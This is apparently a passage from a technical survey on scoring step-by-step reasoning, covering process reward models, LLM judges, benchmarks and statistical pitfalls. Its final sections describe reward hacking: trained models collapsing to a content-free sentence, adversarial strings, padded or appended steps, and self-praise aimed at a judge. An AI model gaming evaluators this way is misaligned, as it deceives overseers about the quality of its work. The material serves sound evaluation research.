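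They tested this by choosing the best of eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for three of their PRMs.

| Training labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd*) | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Human labels (*PRM800K*) | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Continuations and judge in agreement | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

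The pattern fits the argument, but the differences are small and inconsistent. For the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM, using the last step's score gave 64.1%, slightly below the 64.5% from using the minimum. When a larger model wrote the solutions, the PRM in the table's first row got between 69.3% and 69.5% under all three rules. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also found that using the last step's score works poorly with human labels and much better with automatic ones. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step and the product gave nearly the same results.

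*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) reports that the minimum and the product did poorly with a scorer trained on automatic labels. Rules that emphasize high scores, such as the mean of the odds, r/(1 - r), did much better. By that rule, the chain with the bad step scores 15.25 and the mediocre chain 2.33. Such a rule may help find right answers when low scores are unreliable, but it would be a poor way to find faulty reasoning.

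All of these tests count correct answers, so they do not show which rule best identifies sound chains. Even the minimum step score can be a score for the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

Some methods explicitly give the final answer priority. *PRISM* (2026) combines step labels into a ratio, but caps the total below 0.3 if a verifier marks the final answer wrong and sets a floor of 0.5 if it marks the answer right. Good steps can therefore improve a chain's rank only among chains with the same verdict. A chain that reaches the right answer through bad steps still gets at least 0.5, so an evaluator looking for such chains should use the ratio alone.

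When scorers are compared using different rules for combining step scores, part of any difference in their results may also come from the rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, uses the product for three PRMs and the minimum for three others. These choices follow the original papers, which is fair to each method as published.

An evaluator that scores correctness and informativeness separately also has to combine those two scores. Prasad and colleagues had a model write 20 chains for each GSM8K problem, ranked them by each score, and chose the chain with the lowest sum of ranks. Ranks can be added even though the scores have different scales. The chosen chains had the right answer 20.5% of the time, compared with 19.6% using correctness alone, 18.7% using informativeness alone and 17.3% for the model's single default answer.

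### Chains that retract their own errors

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains in which they try an idea, doubt it and start again. A short version for the pens problem might read:

1. "3 * 12 = 36 pens."
2. "She gives away 8, so 36 + 8 = 44."
3. "Wait, that is wrong, because giving pens away means subtracting."
4. "36 - 8 = 28 pens are left."

Suppose a scorer gives these steps 0.95, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.95. The minimum is 0.1 and the product is about 0.03, although the argument for the answer is sound. Step 2 is wrong, so its low score is correct. The problem is that the minimum and the product both count step 2 as part of the argument.

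The low score for step 3 is wrong. The step is true, but it contradicts the step before it, and a consistency check is designed to detect contradictions. Lee and Hockenmaier expect such corrections to get low utility scores too, because their wording has little to do with the final answer.

PRMs have a further disadvantage because the labels in *PRM800K* and similar datasets stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them gets no examples of a correct step after a wrong one. Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions that all had correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made mistakes and corrected them. The table shows how often each PRM classified the solutions as correct.

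| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues then had a language model label training data by two rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct. In the pens chain, only step 2 would be incorrect. The PRM trained on these labels had an F1 of 0.83 for individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best existing PRM. It also chose the correct answer from 64 attempts on 81.6% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 77.8%. The test chains came from the same model as the training chains and had the same kind of step boundaries, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of chains.

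Labels from continuations can credit a wrong step if the model recovers from it, and they become even less reliable on such chains. When Yang and colleagues had two different models write the continuations, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to identify continuations that succeed only because they explicitly correct the step, and stops counting them in the step's favor.

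### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which tests how well judges and PRMs find errors in long chains. It contains 1,236 chains from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average about 4,400 tokens.

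Labeling every line would have been slow, so the researchers split each chain at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. The average chain has 16 sections. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked whether each section was useful, contained an error, tried a new strategy or reflected on earlier work. The labeling cost about $15 per chain.

In one study, 27% of the reasoning was judged redundant, and about two thirds of the reflections did not lead to the right answer. The researchers had selected chains likely to contain errors, so typical chains may be less wasteful.

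Judges had to list all the faulty sections in a chain. For PRMs, a section counted as faulty if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. The F1 in the table is averaged over chains.

| Scorer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, judge | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, judge | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, judge | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
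| o1-preview, judge | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |

Even the best judge missed more than 40% of the faulty sections, and most of the sections it flagged were sound. The 7-billion-parameter PRM had scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, which asks only for the first error in much shorter solutions. Judges did worse as chains got longer, while PRMs were steadier. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own chains than on those of other models, which supports the worry that a judge overlooks mistakes it would make itself. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so current judges may do much better.

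The advantage of judges over PRMs depends on the cut-off. When He and colleagues instead set the cut-off at the 5th percentile of all scores, the same 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 46.5, higher than any judge's. They consider this figure inflated because the cut-off forces the PRM to flag a fixed proportion. But their main cut-off also comes from the scores on the test data, so neither figure measures how well the PRM would do with a cut-off chosen in advance.

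Ranking a chain's sections by PRM score requires no cut-off. The lowest-scoring section in a chain was faulty about 49% of the time, and the five lowest-scoring sections included 83% of the faulty ones, counting at most five faulty sections per chain. The ranking is useful for deciding which parts of a long chain to read first.

### Sections, graphs or only the final solution

Sections make long chains manageable for human annotators, but a mistake and its correction will often fall within the same section, where one label has to cover both. If annotators mark the section as faulty, the retracted error still counts against the chain, and if they mark it as sound, the data won't record the error.

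A graph keeps the steps separate and, like PARC, records which earlier steps each one relies on. In the pens chain, step 4 relies on step 1 but not on the 44 in step 2. An evaluator could take the minimum over only the steps the answer depends on, which gives 0.95 instead of 0.1. As with PARC, a missing link can hide an error.

*Graph of Verification* (2025) checks reasoning along such links and rules out circular arguments. According to *LCoT-GV* (2026), however, methods of this kind mostly deal with short chains. For long chains, *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) builds a tree and labels each thought as continuing or revising an earlier one. Banfi and colleagues note that a tree shows abandoned attempts clearly but cannot represent a step that combines results from two branches.

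Banfi and colleagues therefore use a graph. A small language model labels the relation between every pair of steps, and a neural network learns from the pattern of links without the text. Across three models' chains on graduate-level science questions, it predicted whether the answer was right 65% to 71% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% for trees and 58% to 66% for a simple baseline. It recognized about two thirds of the redundant steps but only 8% of the hallucinated ones. The labels for redundant and hallucinated steps came from GPT-5 Mini, not people, but the contrast makes sense because redundancy depends on a step's relation to other steps, while a false statement can occupy the same place in a graph as a true one. An evaluator can use the graph to find which steps matter but still needs another scorer to check whether they are correct.

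The simplest alternative is to ignore the exploration and score only the model's final solution. This is shorter, easier to label, and normally free of retractions, so taking the minimum step score is reasonable again. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking for difficult open-ended mathematics, prompts its judge to mark every step that relies on an earlier error as incorrect. That rule fits a finished argument because any error still in it has not been corrected. Scoring the final solution works for checking whether the argument offered to the reader holds up, but studying how the model found its answer requires the long chain, because the final solution may leave out a guess or a failed check that the answer depended on.

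## Testing a metric against known errors

After choosing a scorer, a step size and a rule for combining scores, an evaluator still needs to check whether the resulting metric detects errors. This takes six stages: choose the errors, obtain labels, pick a statistic, compare the metric with simple baselines, set a threshold, and test on new data. A mistake at any stage can make a weak metric look strong. Golovneva and colleagues published unusually detailed results for ROSCOE, which show how this happens.

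### Choosing the errors

Errors that a program inserts are usually easier to detect than the ones models make. ROSCOE's Info-Chain score, which compares the whole chain with the whole source, shows this. The table gives its Somers' D for steps that a program negated and for factual errors that annotators found in model-written chains. Golovneva and colleagues use negation to simulate factual errors, so the two columns should measure much the same ability.

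| Embedding model | Negated steps, five datasets | Models' factual errors, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on perturbed chains | 0.462 to 0.967 | -0.225 to 0.222 |
| Ordinary SimCSE | 0.045 to 0.524 | -0.005 to 0.271 |

With the fine-tuned model, the worst result on negated steps is better than the best result on real factual errors, while the two ranges overlap with the ordinary model. The two columns come from different datasets, which may explain part of the gap.

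Hallucinations show why errors inserted by a program differ from errors made by a model. The program inserts a random step from another chain, usually about an unrelated topic. In a real example, a problem says that two basketball players ordered vegetarian meals, and the model counts "a total of 2 ounces of meat" for them. That step is about the same players and dinner as the problem, so a similarity score has little basis for flagging it.

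Inserted errors are still useful for controlled tests, such as checking whether a score keeps falling as errors accumulate. Golovneva and colleagues put one, two or three errors into chains from MATH and EntailmentBank. ROSCOE's alignment and similarity families behaved consistently on both datasets, while the older metrics had low and fluctuating correlations. But if the goal is to evaluate a particular model, at least some of the test errors should come from that model.

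### Two repetitions and a correlation of 0.98

Some types of error rarely occur naturally. Among the 200 model-written chains from GSM8K, annotators found four with a grammar error and two with a repetition. ROSCOE's Self-Consistency score has a D of 0.98 for repetition, its highest for any error on that dataset, but this value is based on only those two chains.

Two repetitive chains and 198 sound ones form 396 pairs, and a D of 0.98 means that about 392 of them are in the right order, so both repetitive chains rank near the bottom. This is unlikely to be luck, because only 9 of the 19,900 ways to place two chains in the ranking would put them that low. But D depends here on only two repetitive chains. If annotators found a third and it ranked in the middle, D would drop to about 0.65.

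It is also unclear which feature of the two chains affected the score. BERTScore, used here only to compare each chain with its source, had a D of 0.955 for the same repetitions, although it does not compare steps with each other. Both metrics may have responded to something else the two chains have in common.

### Obtaining labels

Labeling was slow even for short chains. Golovneva and colleagues' experts needed about two and a half minutes per chain, so one pass through all 965 chains takes about 40 hours. Only ten of the 965 contained a repetition. At that rate, finding 50 natural repetitions would require labeling about 4,800 chains, which would take about 200 hours.

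Crowd workers were not accurate enough to replace the experts, and inaccurate labels limit how well any metric can score. Suppose annotators call 100 chains sound and 100 faulty, and are wrong about ten in each group. Pairing each chain in one group with each chain in the other gives 10,000 pairs. A perfect metric's ordering would agree with the labels on 8,100 pairs and contradict them on 100. In the other 1,800, both chains are actually sound or both faulty, so on average these pairs add nothing to D. Its D would therefore be (8,100 - 100)/10,000 = 0.80.

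An evaluator who doesn't know the labels' error rate can't tell whether a D of 0.7 is mediocre or close to the highest value those labels allow. Having several people label the same chains separately gives some idea of the error rate.

### How reporting the maximum inflates a result

Accuracy is a poor statistic for rare errors. A metric that labels every GSM8K chain free of repetition is right 99% of the time, but its Somers' D is 0 because all its scores are tied. Somers' D can also mislead if researchers calculate many values and report the highest.

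Suppose a score is unrelated to errors, and its measured D is either 0.1 or -0.1 with equal probability, so D averages 0. If a researcher tests two such scores and reports the better one, the reported D is -0.1 only when both scores have a D of -0.1, which happens a quarter of the time. The average reported D is 0.75 × 0.1 - 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. With five scores, it is 0.094.

The effect is larger when errors are rare. The table shows what to expect from 20 independent scores that are all useless, tested on 200 chains.

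| Faulty chains among the 200 | Standard deviation of D by chance | Expected D of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 (as for logic errors on GSM8K) | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 13 (as for redundancy) | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 2 (as for repetition) | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Each value in ROSCOE's summary table for human-labeled chains is such a maximum. For the alignment family without a reference, it is the best of 36 values, from four scores on each of nine error types. Because the scores in a family are related, the inflation is smaller than it would be for independent scores, but the table still omits large differences between error types. On GSM8K, the family's reported value of 0.392 is for redundancy, while its best value for logic errors is 0.183.

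Golovneva and colleagues also leave out values that are not statistically significant before they take the maximum, which creates a bias of its own. With 57 faulty chains, D has to reach about 0.18 to be significant, so if a score's true D is 0.15, every positive value that gets into the table will be too high.

The same filter can make the older metrics' results look worse. On CosmosQA, the summary gives ROUGE-L a "maximum" of -0.441. Golovneva and colleagues measured values for it as high as 0.252, but only two of its values were significant, and both were negative.

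The 0.98 for repetition did not pass the filter either. The significance test relies on a large-sample approximation, which is unsuitable for two errors. The summary therefore gives 0.345 for the logical inference family on GSM8K. Prasad and colleagues print the 0.98 in their own comparison without marking which values are significant, so the two papers show very different figures for the same scores on the same chains.

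A simple remedy is to split the labeled chains in half, choose the best score using one half, and report its D on the other. Printing the number of errors beside each value would also help.

### Simple baselines

A metric should do better than methods that require no understanding of the reasoning. For step scores, these include counting the steps, searching for duplicate sentences and, if the correct answer is known, checking the final answer. ROSCOE's published comparisons include many text-similarity metrics but none of these checks. The step count is the most important one missing, since several of ROSCOE's scores tend to fall as chains get longer.

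For a yes-or-no verdict, the simplest baselines are accepting everything and guessing at random. They are worth reporting because some trained scorers do worse than random guessing on the benchmarks below.

### Setting a threshold and testing on new data

Using a metric to reject faulty chains, rather than only rank them, requires a threshold. Golovneva and colleagues show that neither their scores nor the older metrics have a threshold that works everywhere.

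When the program repeated a step, Info-Chain separated sound and faulty chains well within each dataset, with a D of 0.871 on EntailmentBank and 0.995 on EQASC. A cut-off of about 0.95 works on EntailmentBank but would mark nearly every EQASC chain as faulty, including the sound ones, because all the scores there are lower.

The same thing can happen to trained scorers. The Skywork PRMs output a number for each step, so Zheng and colleagues needed a cut-off, and they chose the one that gave the best result on the GSM8K part of *ProcessBench*. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model then scored 70.8 on GSM8K but only 22.9 on OlympiadBench and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. A PRM that they trained themselves, which makes its own yes-or-no predictions, fell less, from 68.2 on GSM8K to 50.7 on OlympiadBench and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. Because the cut-off was fitted to GSM8K, Skywork's score there is somewhat too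 high, and part of its decline on the other two may come from the cut-off rather than the model.

An evaluator should fit the threshold on a small labeled sample of the chains to be scored, then measure the error rate on other chains from the same source.

The test problems should also be new to the metric. Zheng and colleagues trained their PRM on *PRM800K* after removing the problems it shares with *ProcessBench*. Ideally, the test errors should also arise in a different way from the training errors, since ROSCOE's fine-tuned embeddings did well on new problems as long as the program that made the training errors had altered them too.

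### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

Later benchmarks avoid many of these problems by using one fixed task and publishing the labels. *ProcessBench* (December 2024) contains 3,400 solutions from 12 open models in the Qwen and Llama families. For each solution, a judge or PRM has to identify the first wrong step or output that there is none.

Annotators had to pass an exam before starting. Three of them labeled each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators could agree. Among the remaining solutions without an error, the first three annotators had all agreed on 95.9% of those from GSM8K and 80.1% of those from Omni-MATH. For solutions with an error, the figures were 66.7% and 47.8%.

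Discarding solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases that experts find hardest, so a judge's score on *ProcessBench* is probably higher than it would be on a random sample of solutions. Unlike the judges and PRMs, the annotators also had the reference solutions, because even people with doctoral-level training hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem.

The benchmark's main statistic is an F1 score, but not the usual one based on precision and recall. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names the correct first error, and b the share of sound solutions that it accepts. Then:

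F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

The table applies the formula to three invented judges, each tested on 100 faulty and 100 sound solutions.

| Judge | First error found | Sound solutions accepted | Average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 95 | 67.5 | 56.3 |
| Balanced | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The lenient and balanced judges have the same average, but the balanced one has a higher F1. A judge that accepts everything has an F1 of zero. To get credit for catching an error, a judge must also flag the step where it occurs. If a chain contains "3 * 12 = 38" and then "38 - 8 = 30", a judge that flags only the second step gets no credit, even though it correctly noticed that something was wrong.

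In the original tests by Zheng and colleagues, prompted judges did much better than trained scorers (PRMs). On average, the judge o1-mini scored 87.9, the best PRM 56.5 and the *Math-Shepherd* PRM 31.5. PRM scores also dropped more on harder problems. On GSM8K, o1-mini scored 93.2 and the best PRM 68.2, but on Omni-MATH they scored 82.4 and 44.3. The open judges had a small advantage because their verdicts were majority votes over eight attempts, while o1-mini had only one.

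Trained scorers improved quickly after that. In January 2025, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 78.3.

### PRMBench and kinds of error

*ProcessBench* shows whether a judge can find an error but not which kinds it misses. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test for this, with 6,216 cases and 83,456 labeled steps. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from *PRM800K* to contain a particular kind of error. Eight of the nine classes contain errors, with about 750 cases each. The ninth contains 165 error-free alternative solutions, which test whether a scorer accepts different methods.

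Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases. They found that more than 92% of the changes were correct and reasonable, and that more than 98% of the altered solutions differed from the originals. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, up to about 500 cases could have a badly made error. The volunteers were checking GPT-4o's work, so their results don't measure how often people labeling the steps from scratch would agree.

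The benchmark's score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognizing faulty steps and one for correct steps. Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, so a difference of a few points may not matter in practice. Random guessing scores 50. The table compares one of the best judges with the best trained scorer.

| What the chain contains | Gemini 2.0 Thinking (judge) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (trained) | Humans |
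|---|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary step | 68.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 63.8 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| A claim that contradicts known facts | 72.9 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Two steps that contradict each other | 71.3 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| A rule that doesn't apply in this case | 71.0 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| A false claim made with confidence | 71.8 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| A missing condition or assumption | 60.3 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
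| A subtly altered claim that looks right | 65.7 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| No error, but a different method | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.2 |
| Overall | 68.8 | 68.2 | 83.8 |

Overall, the judge and the trained scorer (the PRM) perform almost equally. The PRM is somewhat better at detecting several kinds of false claim, but its score of 50.4 on finding unnecessary steps is no better than guessing. That score is a failure only if the PRM should measure a step's utility as well as its validity.

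Missing conditions are the hardest class of false reasoning for both. ROSCOE, a very different kind of scorer, also had the most trouble with missing steps.

The near-perfect results in the last class mean little, because a judge that accepts every step would also score high there. The judge MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 in that class but 49.4 overall, slightly worse than random guessing. Many PRMs are also too lenient. ReasonEval-7B recognized 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of faulty ones, while GPT-4o recognized 82.9% of correct steps and 58.2% of faulty ones.

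GPT-4o wrote the errors, so they may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes while trying to solve a problem. Song and colleagues also took solutions from both the training and test portions of *PRM800K*. Several PRMs were trained on that dataset, so their training data may include the correct versions of some of these solutions, along with their labels.

### Hard2Verify and open-ended proofs

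Most problems in the two older benchmarks have a short final answer, so a judge can sometimes detect a bad solution just by solving the problem. In *Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, such as proofs. Its 80 problems come from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions without tools, and the benchmark includes 200 of them, with 1,860 steps in total.

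Experts labeled 1,080 of the steps correct and 780 incorrect. To be correct, a step had to be true and properly justified, and it could not rely on an earlier mistake. After the first annotation, each solution went through three rounds of human review. Reviewers who can see an existing label may be inclined to accept it, so this process is not directly comparable to the separate votes in *ProcessBench*.

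The labeling took more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution, compared with two and a half minutes for ROSCOE's annotators. Human labeling takes longer as problems get harder, which is also when people most need an automatic scorer.

*Hard2Verify* includes the same task as *ProcessBench*, finding the first error, and uses the same F1 formula. The table lists *ProcessBench* scores from December 2024 and January 2025, *PRMBench* scores from 2025, and *Hard2Verify* scores from October 2025.

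| Model | Type | *ProcessBench* | *PRMBench* | *Hard2Verify*, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Judge | | | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Judge | | | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | | | 52.5 |
| o1-mini | Judge | 87.9 | 68.8 | |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Judge | 61.2 | | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained | 73.5 | 65.5 | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Trained | 42.1 | 65.1 | 8.4 |

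The best PRM loses more than half of its score between *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify*. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, solutions from stronger models, and a stricter standard for a correct step, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. Still, a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good result on another. Skywork-PRM-7B nearly matches the Qwen PRM of the same size on *PRMBench* but scores more than 30 points lower on *ProcessBench*.

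Weaker judges fail mainly by accepting almost every step. When GPT-4.1 had to label all the steps, its average accuracy on correct and incorrect steps was 56.2%, and its F1 was 24.7. Together, these scores imply separate accuracies of about 98% and 14%. Since weak judges tend to be lenient, GPT-4.1 must have recognized nearly all the correct steps and only one in seven of the incorrect ones. That makes it nearly useless for finding errors, although its 56% average suggests weak but useful performance.

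GPT-5 had an F1 of 85.8 for labeling all the steps, compared with 60.3 for the best PRM on that task, UniversalPRM-7B. So prompted judges were far ahead of trained scorers on frontier mathematics in late 2025. GPT-5 had written some of the solutions it judged, which might have raised or lowered its score. All the models in the table are more than a year old, and newer judges may do much better.

### Choosing among sampled answers

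A metric can also be tested indirectly, without step labels, by using it to choose among a model's sampled answers. Prasad and colleagues did this with both ReCEval and ROSCOE, choosing among 20 reasoning chains from the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL for each GSM8K problem.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The model's single default answer | 17.3% |
| Chosen by ROSCOE's similarity and alignment scores | 17.8% |
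| Chosen by ROSCOE's repetition scores | 18.6% |
| Chosen by ROSCOE's contradiction scores | 19.0% |
| Chosen by ReCEval's correctness and informativeness | 20.5% |

ReCEval does best, but it leads ROSCOE by only 1.5 percentage points, or about 20 problems if Prasad and colleagues used all 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. They do not report the accuracy of picking one of the 20 chains at random, which would show how much the metric contributed. They also do not report the accuracy of choosing the most common answer, a baseline that needs no metric and that several PRMs have failed to beat.

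Even a large improvement would not prove that a metric judges steps correctly. Suppose a model writes three chains for the pens problem. One is the reference solution, one is chain B with its answer of 44, and one says "3 * 12 = 38" and then "38 - 8 = 28". The test gives full credit for choosing the third chain, although both of its calculations are wrong. A metric only has to avoid the chain ending in 44, which it could do by checking just the last line. This gap is serious on hard problems, since about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers in *ProcessBench* contain a faulty step.

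The result also depends on the model that writes the chains. If all 20 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every metric gets the same score on it.

Song and colleagues checked whether the PRMs that were best at choosing correct solutions also had the highest *PRMBench* scores. They had seven PRMs choose among eight QwQ solutions to each problem, using problems from several datasets. Somers' D between the two rankings was -0.05. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 47.0 on *PRMBench*, below random guessing, but chose a correct solution 74.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5 and chose a correct solution 73.4% of the time.

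Seven PRMs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and their answer-selection results were so close (72.7% to 75.1%) that small changes could reorder them. Still, a PRM that can't distinguish good steps from bad ones picked answers as well as one that can. Someone who only wants right answers can reasonably rely on the selection test. A better test for a metric meant to judge reasoning would use only chains that reach the right answer, some with a faulty step, and count how often the metric selects a sound one. This test needs step labels again, but a metric can't pass it just by identifying right answers.

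## Why a high score can mislead

The chains in a labelled test set come from models that were not optimized for the metric. Using the metric to rank or train models changes this, because both uses favour chains that score well, whether or not their reasoning is sound. Even an accurate step score doesn't establish how the model reached its answer.

### Every reference-free metric has a best output

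Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a general argument against using such metrics to measure progress. Their examples come from machine translation and summarization. A translation program scores each possible translation y of a text x and searches for the y with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also depends only on x and y, so anyone can search for its best output in the same way:

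best output = the y that maximizes M(x, y)

Anyone who has a reference-free translation metric can build the top-scoring system by using the metric to choose its translations. This doesn't work with a reference-based metric, because the program has no access to the reference while it is translating. Other systems can raise their reference-free scores by producing text similar to the top-scoring system's, even if a better translation looks different.

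The metric Prism-src is the average log-probability that a translation model gives to each token of a translation. In one example, a German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has quite a hangover. The German word for a hangover, "Kater", also means a tomcat, and the translation that maximizes Prism-src says he has "only one powerful cat". It scores -0.4, while the correct human translation scores -1.6. Only one of the German-to-English systems scored lower than the human translations.

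Deutsch and colleagues then used each metric's best output in place of the human reference and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled it. This similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with the Prism-src score, and correlations of 0.92 and 0.88 with the scores from the other two metrics they tested.

The correlations alone don't prove a harmful bias. If a metric is good, the translation it scores highest will be a good one, and other good translations will resemble it. Deutsch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues that found no sign that such similarity distorted Prism-src's ranking of systems, but they argue that the bias exists even if that study found no harm from it. The low scores for human translations are stronger evidence, since those translations are very likely better than the machine ones. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting reference-free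 scores as diagnostic statistics rather than trying to raise them.

### How far the argument applies to reasoning

It applies almost word for word to ROSCOE's similarity scores. Suppose a "solution" to the pens problem just copies the problem's two sentences. Each step has a cosine of 1 with a source sentence, so Faithfulness-Step and Info-Step are both exactly 1, the highest possible score. A correct solution will normally score lower because "28 pens are left" is not in the source, so training a model to maximize these scores would train it to copy the problem.

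But reasoning differs from translation because a step such as "36 + 8 = 28" is false whoever writes it, whereas people can disagree about which translation is best. A calculator or a proof checker such as Lean also needs no reference solution, and it gives its top score to every chain that passes its checks. Maximizing that score doesn't harm validity, as long as the formal version of each step matches the original. A checker can also confirm a proof it could never have found, so its ability to solve problems doesn't limit what it can evaluate.

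The aims also differ. Deutsch and colleagues want systems to write like people, so they count a preference for machine text over human text as a fault. In mathematics, a solution doesn't need to resemble a human one to be good, and the main concern is that a scorer will reject valid methods it rarely saw in training. The high scores on *PRMBench*'s alternative solutions do little to ease that concern, because lenient scorers also do well on them.

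Even a perfect validity check can pass useless steps. Judges and process reward models (PRMs) estimate validity rather than prove it, so this argument doesn't show how bad their highest-scoring chains would be. Training a model to raise the score is one way to find out.

### What models learn when the step score is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions, each one receives a reward, and training makes solutions with high rewards more likely. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. The only reward was a PRM's score. They ran the experiment with two PRMs and combined each one's step scores by the rule that suits it.

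| PRM | Rule | Score after training | Correct answers | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Last step | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 4% at most | Elaborate but wrong solutions |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Minimum | 1.0 | 0% | One sentence, the same for every problem |

The sentence was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step, and the minimum does not penalize what is missing. The model converged on it within the first 100 training steps.

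For the Skywork PRM, Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from style. The model's average score on new problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641. When they had its solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% is also hard to attribute to better reasoning, since the model still got almost every answer wrong.

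This experiment was an unusually hard test. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve very few AIME problems, so it had almost no correct solutions to learn from. For a stronger model, solving the problem might be the easiest way to get a high score. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors", but their own results don't fully support this. When they changed the numbers in a problem but kept the old solution, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.01 for rephrasing. A PRM that detected only fluency would not respond so differently to the two changes. But removing the problem altogether lowered the score by only 0.07, so the PRM can give high scores to steps even when it has no problem to check them against.

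They also searched for strings of text that raise the scores of wrong solutions. A string of 100 tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions to new problems. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen PRM's score fell. Yet the Qwen PRM gave a perfect score to an empty sentence, so a PRM's resistance to one kind of manipulation is little evidence that it will resist another.

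### The combining rule affects which trick works

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports models exploiting step-by-step rewards in three ways. Some added many extra steps, some reduced the solution to a single step, and some attempted the given problem and then appended a different, already solved problem. In the last case, the scorer gave the whole response full marks although the model had failed the given problem.

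The first two result from how scores are combined. One of the rewards in *ScalePRM* weights the average step score at 40% and a verdict on the whole solution at 60%. Suppose a solution has five steps, four scored at 1 and one at 0, for an average of 0.8. If the model adds 15 trivial but correct steps, the average rises to 19/20 = 0.95 and the reward goes up by 0.06, even though the argument hasn't improved.

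Other formulas favor short solutions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. This logarithm is never positive, so if training adds up the rewards, an extra step can never raise the total. Five good steps at 0.95 score 5 × ln 0.95 = -0.26, while a single vague step at 0.99 scores higher, at -0.01. *ScalePRM* links the three exploits to missing safeguards, such as a required format or a penalty based on the number of steps. These safeguards block the known exploits, but a model may find others.

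Prompted judges have the same problem. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model had to predict how software would respond to an action, and a judge model scored the predictions. The model learned to praise its own output, for example by stating that an operation had been completed with every field filled in correctly. Although the task was not step-by-step reasoning, a model could just as easily add "This step is clearly correct" to a reasoning chain.

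### Why DeepSeek avoided step scores

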